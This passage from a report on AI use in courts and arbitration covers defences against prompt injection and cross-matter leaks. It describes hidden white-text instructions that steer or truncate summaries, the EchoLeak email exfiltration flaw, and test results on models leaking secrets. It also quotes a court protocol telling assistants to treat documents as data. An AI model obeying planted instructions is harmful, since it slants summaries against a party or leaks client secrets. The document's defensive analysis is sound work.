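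For lawyers, the biggest weakness of the mixed tasks is that they measure only harmful actions, such as sending out private data, deleting files or moving money. They would not count a summary that omits the hospital owner's limitation defence, so an arbitrator can't use the 1.0% rate to estimate how often planted text would distort a summary.

### Detectors

The simplest detectors search for known phrases. David C advises caution about these detectors because an attacker can reword an instruction in many ways. Other detectors use a language model, which handles new wording better.

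Anthropic's probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success by more than three-quarters, so detectors are worth having. But *Beyond guardrails*, from the software company Red Hat, explains that a small detector can miss an instruction that the larger model behind it understands and follows, while one as capable as that model makes every request slower and more expensive. Red Hat compares detectors to the filters that protect websites, which are a useful safety net but don't make a badly built site secure.

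A detector built on a language model also has to read the planted text, so attackers can target it. Al Masoud and colleagues include LLM judges in their survey both as a defence and as a target. Determined attackers have beaten many published defences, according to two studies summarised in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

The same paper argues that the defences most likely to last rely on things an attacker can't easily change, such as a document's origin. In a legal dispute, the case file normally records which party produced each exhibit, so an assistant could treat everything from the opponent as untrusted without guessing which sentences are dangerous.

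Detectors still do little about false statements, as Heimann and colleagues found with contracts.

### Letting the model read but not act

It is safer to assume that some planted text will get through and to limit what it can do. David C recommends fixed rules in ordinary software over relying on the model's behaviour, and repeats a principle from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's. The contractor can't send email from the owner's law firm, so an assistant reading the contractor's exhibits shouldn't be able to either.

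CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies a similar idea by dividing the work. Suppose the owner's lawyer asks for a summary of the contractor's site diaries, saved in the case folder:

1. A planning model sees only the lawyer's request. It writes the steps, which are to find the diaries, summarise them and save the result.
2. A reading model sees the diaries but has no access to email, folders or any other tool. It can only return text.
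3. Ordinary software carries out the steps, keeps track of where each piece of information came from, and blocks any use that the rules forbid.

An instruction in a diary might affect the reading model's summary, but it can't add a fourth step that sends the summary to the contractor. The plan also makes the assistant less flexible. If a diary mentions an important photograph in another folder, the assistant can't look for it unless the plan allows that.

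Progent, another design of this type, sets rules for which tools an assistant may use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing both designs against attackers who know the rules, using 97 tasks and 629 attack cases. It leaves open whether either design would resist a strong, tailored attack, since earlier defences also seemed effective until someone tested them that way. The tests would also count how often a system asks the user for approval. This is worth measuring because a lawyer who gets 40 requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

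Dividing the work protects the summary only if the documents are divided too. If the arbitrator's assistant summarises the owner's defence in a session containing only the owner's documents, the contractor's text can't affect that summary. This takes little effort and needs no detector. But the assistant will eventually have to compare the two sides, and it should then start from summaries the parties have already checked.

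### Can anyone solve prompt injection completely?

The National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to plan for some risk of prompt injection to remain. In December 2025 David C wrote that there was "a good chance" nobody would ever properly fix it the way programmers fixed SQL injection, an older attack on databases. The centre advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

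OpenAI also acknowledged that month that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The Decoder's headline about Opus 5 was more hopeful, as the model had resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In Anthropic's September tests, which used 110 browser environments, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 2.1% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them, so the safeguards were still needed to stop some attacks.

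Anthropic doesn't claim a complete solution to prompt injection. In its September card, the company calls it one of its highest priorities and warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

Two of these statements are about a year old, and models have become much harder to trick since then. But none of the newer results changes the basic problem that the model receives instructions and evidence as one stream of text. A firm can still guard against theft by removing the assistant's ability to send anything out. No equivalent measure protects a summary from manipulation, because the documents have to influence what the assistant writes.

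### Checking the answer

An output filter searches each answer for prohibited content before the user receives it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives strong evidence for this approach. It used an automated attacker that learned from its failures to run more than 20,000 attacks on nine set-ups, trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. An output filter written in ordinary software let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

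GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all leaked every secret under their standard safety settings, though Claude took longer. A newer model might take longer still to leak them, but a filter doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

The filter worked well because the researchers knew exactly which secrets to look for. A law firm can list passwords and names, but not everything that would reveal a client's position. For example, a filter that blocks the owner's limit of 4 million would still let through the mediator's draft suggesting 3.5 million.

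A list of secrets doesn't help against a slanted summary, but the CNJ suggests a check that can help a little. Software can block or flag phrases such as "I order the defendant to pay", because a tool that only summarises shouldn't write as if it were deciding the case. This would catch a crude instruction to rule for one side, but not a subtler one to make that side's argument sound better.

The CNJ recommends fixed answer formats for tools that sort cases as well as for summaries. A sorting tool would give its suggested category, a confidence level, the basis for the suggestion and other categories that might fit. Fixed fields leave less room for free text, and an empty field is easy to notice.

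A form could list common legal defences, such as limitation, and require the assistant to mark each one as "raised", "not raised" or "unclear" in every case. This should help prevent omissions if the relevant paragraphs reached the model, but it can't cover an argument that isn't on the form.

Links to page numbers let a reader check each statement, and software can confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page. To help find omissions, the assistant could list the parts of a document that its summary never cites. The list would include paragraphs 112 to 118 of the owner's defence, along with a lot of harmless background, but a lawyer can scan uncited headings much faster than 60 pages.

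### Keeping one matter's secrets out of another

Defences against cross-matter leakage mostly rely on ordinary access control, which is older and better understood than defences against injection. Each measure has drawbacks, and none blocks every route by which secrets can leak.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate store for each matter | A search in one case finding documents from another | Notes the assistant saves about a user who works on both cases | No search across the firm's past work |
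| Access rights checked at every retrieval | A barred lawyer finding files through an out-of-date index | Theft through someone who has proper access | Slower searches, and permissions that staff must keep correct |
| Short retention | Old files and chats sitting with a provider | Anything stolen before deletion | Fewer records for investigating a problem |
| Keys held by the customer | The provider or a thief opening stored files without the key | Text the model is reading at that moment | A lost key can mean lost files |
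| A model run on the firm's own computers | Case material going to an outside provider | Planted text, and mistakes inside the firm | Hardware, specialist staff and often a weaker model |

Separate stores are probably the best starting point, because software can't retrieve a document that isn't in the store. A firm that wants to reuse its old contracts and research can keep a second collection with the clients' secrets removed. Checking access rights at every retrieval protects teams that must share a store.

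Requiring short data retention can limit which models a firm can use. According to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to use it. If a client insists that the provider store nothing, a firm may have to give up a model that resists prompt injection well.

With customer-held keys, the provider encrypts the stored files and the firm controls the key. The firm can withdraw the key when a case ends or after a break-in, which makes the stored copy unreadable. But the provider's system needs access to the readable text while the assistant works on it, so these keys protect files in use much less than stored files.

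Running a model locally removes the outside provider, along with its staff, its logs and the risk that it will be subpoenaed. It also makes the firm responsible for detectors, updates and security testing. Planted text still works on a local model, perhaps more easily if the firm picks an older one. In the *MINE* test, the model that followed most of the attacks despite written warnings was one that anyone can download and run.

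None of these measures would have fully stopped EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data through Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email, because the assistant was using an employee's legitimate access. Separate stores would have reduced how much data the attacker could take.

### A thousand false alarms

Another difficulty for courts that screen every filing for hidden instructions is that such instructions are probably rare. In an invented example, a court receives 100,000 filings in a year, and 20 of them contain hidden instructions. Its detector catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

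| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No hidden instruction | About 1,000 | About 98,980 | 99,980 |

The court gets about 1,019 alerts, and only 19 of them (under 2%) are real, even though the detector is right about 99% of all filings. That share depends heavily on how common hidden instructions are. If 2,000 of the filings had them, about two-thirds of the alerts would be real. Nobody has measured how common they are, so a court can't tell from a detector's advertised accuracy how much to trust an alert.

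Checking the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 170 hours, or a little over four weeks of one person's time. A large court can spare that time. Keeping staff attentive is harder, because there are more than 50 false alarms for every real one. An employee who checks 50 alerts has roughly a two-in-five chance of seeing no real case, and might reasonably start to assume that the next alert is false too. The one filing the detector missed is also a concern, because a judge may read a filing less carefully after it has passed the screening.

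A second automatic check would help by comparing the hidden words in a scan with the visible ones and clearing the files where they match. If this removed 90% of the false alerts and none of the real ones, the court would still have about 100 false alerts and 19 real ones, so most of the people flagged would be innocent.

Those people wouldn't be a random sample, because someone who always files scans or works from the same old template could set off the detector repeatedly. In the original example, a court that automatically fined or even just accused everyone it flagged would be wrong about 98% of the time.

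The CNJ suggests that courts certify in the case record any hidden instruction an AI system finds. The certificate would list the document, the kind of text, what the system did with it, the time and the software version, and the judge would decide on any penalty. Both sides could then respond, but certifying every alert would put a note casting suspicion in the files of about 1,000 innocent people. Staff should check the passage first and certify only what they can confirm, describing the text without accusing the person who filed it.

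## What do existing rules require, and what would be adequate?

Most rules on AI in courts and arbitration cover confidentiality and who makes the decision. Few mention planted text, and those that do are mostly advisory.

The most detailed of the existing rules is the technical note that the Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) sent to Brazil's courts in June 2026. Arbitrators have the *Guideline on the Use of AI in Arbitration (2025)* from the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators (Ciarb) in London, and the 2024 guidelines of the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center (SVAMC), a non-profit body for technology disputes. They also have a 2019 cybersecurity protocol from ICCA (an international council for commercial arbitration), the New York City Bar Association and CPR (an American dispute-resolution institute). The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has guidance for judges in England and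 Wales, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has circulated interim guidance to federal judges, and the European Union has its AI Act.

| Rules | Secrecy | Planted text | Testing | Logs | Incident reports | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNJ note | Output filters, care with sealed data | Covered in detail | Repeated audits with hostile files | Inputs, outputs, versions, user | Leaks and manipulation | No |
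| Ciarb guideline | Vet the tool, protect what goes in | Not mentioned | Reasonable enquiries about the tool | Tribunal may ask for prompts | None | If the parties or tribunal adopt it |
| SVAMC guidelines | Check how the tool handles data | Not mentioned | None | None | None | If adopted |
| ICCA, New York City Bar Association and CPR protocol | Seven groups of security measures | Not mentioned | Optional system audits | Optional monitoring | Yes, with a sample procedure since 2022 | If adopted |
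| English judicial guidance | Nothing private in public chatbots | Warns of white text | None | None | Leaks go to a senior judge and the Judicial Office | Official guidance, no stated penalty |
| US federal interim guidance | General suggestions on security | Full text not public | Full text not public | Full text not public | Full text not public | Each court sets its own policy |
| EU AI Act | Protection against attacks on confidentiality | Protection against manipulated inputs | Before sale | Automatic, kept at least six months | Serious incidents | Yes, once its high-risk rules apply |

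### Brazil's note

The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ) wrote its *Nota Técnica* (2026) to "propose" measures to the courts, so a court that ignores it breaks no order. The note, which the council's members approved unanimously on 9 June, leaves binding rules for later. A binding resolution from 2025 already bans judicial AI systems whose results a person can't review. A court that finds it has one must withdraw the system and record the reasons.

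The CNJ wants to list every court's AI systems on Sinapses, its national platform for judicial AI. Each entry would have at least 15 items, including whether the system takes in outside documents, whether it handles sealed data and how it has performed in adversarial tests. This would fill a gap in the existing risk classes, under which Galileu counts as low risk even though it processes text from litigants.

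The proposed audits would cover the software that prepares documents as well as the model. The CNJ warns that overly brief tests can give a false sense of security, and recommends varied, recurring tests that adapt to the system. New contracts should require safe text extraction, logs, links from each answer to its source and a plan for incidents. Courts would add these requirements to existing contracts gradually, to avoid interrupting essential services.

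The CNJ also treats a document suspected of being contaminated as an incident, even if no data has leaked. The court should then keep the versions of the model and its standing instructions, the settings, the inputs and outputs, and the name of the person who made the request. A court could use those records to rerun the tool under controlled conditions.

The plan's weak point is the order of its three maturity levels. The first requires human supervision, logs and basic output controls, the second safe text extraction, and the third hostile testing. A court could therefore meet the first level without testing its assistant on a hostile petition. The CNJ phased the plan because it thought doing everything at once would strain budgets and encourage courts to comply only on paper. That is fair for systems already in use, but a court buying a new tool to summarise petitions could reasonably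 run a small hostile test first.

Acre, whose court centre endorsed the Minas Gerais note on hidden commands, has also adopted a protocol from a federal appeals court in the northeast. Tribunal de Justiça do Estado do Acre's *Nota Técnica 24/2026* (2026) describes the protocol as a block of instructions that a judge or clerk gives an assistant at the start of each session. Under its 11 guidelines, the assistant must treat case documents as material to read and never as orders, warn the user about suspicious passages, and in serious cases hold back a draft until the user confirms.

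The protocol costs almost nothing and can be used with any product, including one whose provider offers no protection. But the model receives it as text, in the same input as the hostile document. Written warnings of this general kind failed to stop most attacks in the *MINE* test of an older model. The Acre court itself describes the protocol as an aid to human review, and using it shouldn't count as proof that an assistant is safe.

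### Guidance for judges in England and the United States

Under the English guidance of October 2025, judges should treat anything they type into a public chatbot as published to the world. According to the announcement in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, they have a private alternative in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps their data secure as long as they use their judicial accounts.

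The guidance also requires judges always to read the underlying documents. If judges have time to do so, this protects better than anything in the arbitration guidelines against a summary that leaves out an argument. But judges generally don't have to disclose the preparatory work behind a judgment, so a party may never learn that an assistant summarised its case.

Rules on AI use vary across American courts. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told Senator Chuck Grassley in a letter that the federal guidance of July 2025 consists of general, non-technical suggestions. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the courts never published the guidance. The guidance advises judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check whatever it produces. It is one of 30 recommendations from a 24-person task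 force, which may offer more guidance within a year.

Each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy, Texas federal judge Xavier Rodriguez explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). In MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, he said this means "basically 94 independent IT departments". An effort to write national rules for AI in litigation has stalled, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

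Some states have moved faster. New York's interim policy, in effect since October 2025, covers all judges and court employees, even when they do official work on personal devices (CADE Project, *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*). A committee in Indiana has written model policies for trial courts, which O’Malley announced in *From Guardrails to Toolkit* in February 2026. Individual judges can also set their own rules. The law firm Freshfields describes a federal magistrate judge in California who requires lead lawyers to keep records of their prompts.

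### Optional rules for arbitrators

Arbitration guidelines become binding when the parties agree to them or the tribunal adopts them. If a tribunal adopts Ciarb's guideline in an order and a party disobeys, the tribunal can make that party pay more of the costs, or it can draw adverse inferences against that party.

Ciarb advises users to find out where a tool stores data, whether anyone has vetted the tool and whether it is open or closed. It also warns that an AI tool that selects only some of the arguments and exhibits could interfere with a party's right to present its case. The hospital owner's missing limitation defence fits this warning well, although Ciarb doesn't consider that an opponent might cause such an omission deliberately.

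Ciarb's template agreement forbids parties from using AI to produce misleading output, and the SVAMC guidelines forbid using it to mislead the tribunal. Neither ban covers a party who types a hidden instruction by hand, because that party hasn't used AI, just as the Connecticut rule didn't cover Elliott. A tribunal could still act under its general power to protect the proceedings, but a one-line ban on text addressed to an opponent's or tribunal's AI assistant would be clearer.

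The guidelines differ on disclosure. Ciarb encourages arbitrators to consult the parties before using a tool. According to Aceris Law's *Can Arbitrators Ask Artificial Intelligence for Its View on Legal Issues?* (2026), SVAMC doesn't generally require disclosure, except when an arbitrator wants to rely on AI-generated information from outside the record. A March 2026 opinion of the National Academy of Arbitrators requires American labour arbitrators to disclose when they use generative AI to summarise evidence or draft an award, and to get both parties' consent when it helps them make a decision.

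Ciarb's documents also conflict with each other. The main text says arbitrators should not use a tool if the parties disagree about it. Under the longer of Ciarb's two template orders, the tribunal hears the objections and may then use the tool anyway, with written reasons. Parties who adopt that order should settle in advance whether they can veto a tool.

The *ICCA-NYC Bar-CPR Protocol on Cybersecurity in International Arbitration* (2022) requires security measures that are "reasonable in the circumstances of the case", given the risk, the cost, each side's resources and the size of the dispute. It warns that one careless participant can compromise everyone's information, so it extends the measures to experts, translators and document vendors. The 2022 edition added a sample procedure for data breaches and noted that the protocol may also help in mediations.

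The original protocol came out in 2019, before lawyers had assistants of this kind. But its definition of a security incident covers leaks, outages, and anything that may have damaged the integrity of data, including its accuracy. A tribunal could therefore treat a steered summary as an incident without waiting for a new edition.

Although this advice is optional, a court can still set aside the award of an arbitrator who ignores it. Aceris Law reports that Québec's Superior Court set one aside in April 2026 because the reasoning relied centrally on nonexistent authorities and the arbitrator had used AI without control. The court did not object to the use of AI itself. The American challenge in *LaPaglia v. Valve* gives less guidance, because a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction without deciding whether the arbitrator had misused ChatGPT.

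### The EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that courts use to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to facts. Systems used in similar ways in alternative dispute resolution also count if the outcome has legal effects for the parties, as an arbitration award does. Systems used for purely administrative tasks, such as removing names from judgments, are not high-risk under this category.

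The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them, build in logging and human oversight, and protect them against people who try to alter their output by exploiting weaknesses. It names inputs designed to make a model err as one such threat. This provision is the nearest thing to a binding requirement on planted text, though it sets no test for legal documents or maximum failure rate.

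The category covers only tools that decision-makers use, so a law firm's assistant is generally outside it, even when it holds the opponent's secrets. The Act also exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. A provider might claim this exemption for a tool that writes summaries, even though a summary that omits a complete defence can affect the result as much as a bad draft award.

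The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Buyers should check the amended text for the date, and would be wise to put the testing duties in the contract in the meantime.

### What a certificate shows

Providers often answer questions about security with a certificate, such as one for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The provider decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, assesses the risks there and chooses measures to control them. An outside auditor checks this, normally visiting every year over a three-year cycle. The certificate may cover a provider's offices and data storage but not its assistant, so buyers should read the stated scope.

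SOC 2 reports, common in the United States, are written by independent accountants. For a Type 1 report, the accountant assesses whether a company had suitable controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether those controls worked over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include confidentiality and privacy. The full report is more useful than a badge on the company's website because it lists the accountant's tests and any failures.

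ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies a similar approach to managing AI. An auditor reviews the company's responsibilities and policies, and how it assesses its AI systems' risks and effects on people.

None of the three documents requires an auditor to give the assistant a hostile document and compare its summary with a correct one. A company may choose such a test as one of its own controls, and an auditor can then check that the company runs it. Without that test, a provider could honestly hold all three and still sell an assistant that follows instructions hidden in white text. Certificates are still worth having for ordinary security. Access reviews, for example, are meant to catch mistakes like the one at Filevine, where a website exposed a key to a law firm's files.

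### Six requirements for an adequate standard

An adequate standard must cover the harms described so far, which include slanted summaries, leaks between matters, theft, unequal treatment and missing evidence afterwards. Most of its parts already exist in some rule or guideline, but no one has combined them for disputes.

| Requirement | What a named source proposes | What is inferred here from the risks |
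|---|---|---|
| Demands that rise with the tool's role | CNJ: tests in proportion to risk. National Academy of Arbitrators: disclosure for summaries, consent for help with decisions | The four levels set out below |
| Equal security for both sides | ICCA, New York City Bar Association and CPR: reasonable measures by everyone who holds case information | One minimum for both sides, and tests on the kinds of file each side has |
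| Hostile-file tests by an independent party | CNJ: audits of the model and the document software | A tester whom neither the provider nor a party controls, and a count of omissions |
| Separation of matters that can be demonstrated | ICCA, New York City Bar Association and CPR: access only for authorised people | A trial with invented secrets before any real upload |
| Records open to both parties | CNJ: logs, and a note in the case record when a system finds a hidden instruction | Access for both parties to records of the decision-maker's tool, except deliberations |
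| Notice of incidents | ICCA, New York City Bar Association and CPR: a sample breach procedure. CNJ: manipulation counts as an incident | Notice within 72 hours, including for suspected planted text |

The 72-hour period comes from European privacy law, which normally gives organisations that long to report a personal data breach to a regulator. A shorter period might produce notices with little information, but if notice took a month, the tribunal could rely on a bad summary at a hearing.

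The levels should depend on how much work a person would have to redo to notice an error. The requirements are cumulative, so a drafting tool must also meet those for search and summary. All four levels are inferences from the tests and cases.

| The tool's role | Typical harm | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A relevant document never appears, or one from another matter does | Separate store, a list of files it couldn't read, searches for documents known to be there |
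| Summary | An argument disappears | Hostile-file test, page references, and both parties' comments if a decision-maker relies on it |
| Draft | The decision-maker adopts reasoning that someone else has steered | Consent of both parties, a list of issues they have agreed, and the arbitrator's own notes on each issue before reading the draft |
| Decision | The tool's error becomes the result | Separate written consent, hostile tests of complete cases for each version, and a full human reconsideration if either party asks |

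Ciarb considers the risk of searching the case documents "likely far lower" than that of deciding an issue. That is probably right on average, but search still needs its own test, because if it misses the hospital owner's memo, checking the summary later won't recover it.

The independent test should use pairs of files that are identical except for the planted text. Suppose experienced lawyers agree on 40 points that a summary of a long case must contain. If the assistant includes 38 when the file is clean and 31 when it contains the planted text, the planted text caused seven omissions. The other two are ordinary errors that the provider should also fix. The testers should then repeat the test with text favouring the other side, and with scans instead of digital files, to see whether the tool treats the parties equally.

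A few tests show little about how secure an assistant is. If it passes 30 independent hostile trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. After 300 trials without a failure, that upper limit falls to about 1%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives the approximate limit with 95% confidence.) These limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, so testers also need some freedom to adapt their attacks to the particular product.

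Disclosing the records of a tribunal's AI tool needs some care because arbitrators deliberate in private. The parties should receive the list of files the tool processed, the software version, any alerts and every summary the tribunal relied on. An arbitrator's questions to the tool may reveal a provisional view, so the institution could hold those under seal and release them only if a court or a neutral expert needs them. The logs of a party's own assistant may contain legal strategy, and the other side shouldn't see them just because the party used an assistant. Ciarb's template agreement lets the tribunal require a party to disclose prompts so that an output can be reproduced, and it needs an exception for privileged material.

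### Two competitors before the first upload

In an invented example, two makers of van batteries, Alder and Birch, are in arbitration. They once discussed a merger, and Alder alleges that Birch then copied its recipe for a protective coating. Birch says its own chemists had developed the coating years earlier. The file has 80,000 pages, including both companies' recipes and supplier prices. The three arbitrators want an AI assistant to search and summarise the file, but they will write the award themselves.

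The cybersecurity protocol recommends discussing security no later than the first procedural meeting. Its sample clause, quoted in In Principle's *Cybersecurity for international arbitration*, commits the parties to an arbitration conducted "in a secure manner as determined by the arbitral tribunal". Alder and Birch adopt that clause and agree on the list below. No confidential document goes into any assistant until the person responsible has supplied the items on the list.

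| Who | What they must show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Alder and Birch, each | Which assistants will hold the other side's documents, and the contract terms on training, storage and deletion | The *Morgan* and *Jeffries* rulings, for the terms |
| | That its experts and vendors accept the same security measures | ICCA, New York City Bar Association and CPR |
| | Fingerprints of its original files, and a statement that it has checked its filings and knows of no text addressed to an AI | Inference |
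| The tribunal | The tool's name, version and exact tasks, and both parties' written consent | Ciarb for notice and consultation, inference for the rest |
| | How the arbitrators will check summaries, and that the tool keeps no memory between cases | Inference |
| The provider | An independent hostile-file test of the version in use | Inference, building on the CNJ audits |
| | A successful separation trial, and proof that the tool can't send messages or load outside web content | Inference |
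| | A deletion date and a named contact for incidents | *Morgan* and *Jeffries* for deletion, inference for the contact |

For the separation trial, the provider puts a false recipe with an unusual baking temperature, 183.7 degrees, in a workspace that only Alder's lawyers can open. Birch's lawyers, the tribunal's secretary and a user from an unrelated case then ask their own assistants about coating temperatures. The provider repeats this with a false recipe from Birch. If either number appears where it shouldn't, real uploads are delayed. The trial would catch a wrongly set permission before it exposes a trade secret, though a clean result doesn't prove that nothing can ever leak.

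The hostile-file test shows that the assistant does well on emails but misses many points in handwritten laboratory notebooks. Birch's best evidence that it developed the coating first is in 600 pages of such notebooks, so using the tool as it is would favour Alder even though nobody has planted anything. The tribunal therefore orders typed transcripts, which Alder may check against the originals, and the arbitrators agree to read the key pages themselves.

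The recipes themselves fill only 12 pages. The tribunal keeps them out of every assistant, including those of the parties' lawyers, because reading the recipes takes less than an hour and a leak would be irreversible. The protocol supports this kind of distinction, since it suggests stronger measures for trade secrets than for the rest of a file.

Once the work begins, each party gets seven days to point out omissions in any summary the tribunal intends to use. In the third month, the software flags white text in one of Alder's exhibits. The tribunal tells both sides within 72 hours, preserves the file and sets aside the affected summaries. The text turns out to be a searchable layer from a scanner, so the matter ends without either side having accused the other of fraud.

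### Cost, delay and access

Testing an assistant separately for each case would be far too expensive in a dispute over €50,000. An arbitral institution or a group of courts could instead pay for one test that everyone can rely on. To take invented figures, a €90,000 test covering 300 cases would cost €300 per case. The real cost depends on how often the test has to be repeated, since providers replace their models several times a year. A short rerun may be enough after a small update, with a full test only for a new model or new document software.

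The other measures are cheaper. Switching off links and saved memory costs nothing, and many products include separate workspaces as a standard feature. Under the protocol, tribunals should also give special consideration to inexpensive measures. People tend to ignore or evade security measures that are too difficult, which is a practical reason to avoid excess.

Delay is also a reasonable concern. Under Ciarb's longer template order, the parties have 14 days to comment on the tribunal's proposed high-risk use of AI, either can ask for a hearing, and the tribunal then has another 14 days to decide. That could easily take five or six weeks. The tribunal can run the process while the parties prepare their first submissions. It should also begin reading without the assistant while the checks are under way, so that a party gains little by prolonging them.

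People without lawyers have the most to lose from a badly designed standard. Contract terms as strict as those in *Morgan* rule out most cheap tools, and the English guidance notes that a chatbot may be the only source of advice some litigants have. The standard should therefore let people use an ordinary assistant on their own documents, with a plain warning about secrecy. For the opponent's confidential documents, the court or institution could offer a free, tested workspace, because lowering security for litigants without lawyers would put the other side's secrets at risk.

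A tested court tool could also help these litigants by making their handwritten filings easier to read. According to InternetUA, people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals in the US Ninth Circuit last year, many of them by hand, and the court has used AI to turn handwriting into readable text. They would suffer most if the software misread their filings, which is a good reason to include handwriting in the test.

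The hardest objection to answer is that independent testing can give false assurance. Once a tool has passed, a busy arbitrator may stop checking its summaries, and the certificates described above already create this risk. Publishing the failures would help, because "left out 9 of 40 key points when the file was hostile, version 3.2, September" is much more useful to an arbitrator than "passed". The result should lapse when the provider changes the model or the document software. Whatever the result, the arbitrator should always read the parts of the file on which the decision depends.

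Even then, some arbitrators will rely on the label. A tribunal can limit the harm by letting the parties keep checking the summaries after the tool has passed, since each party has the strongest reason to make sure its own arguments are included.
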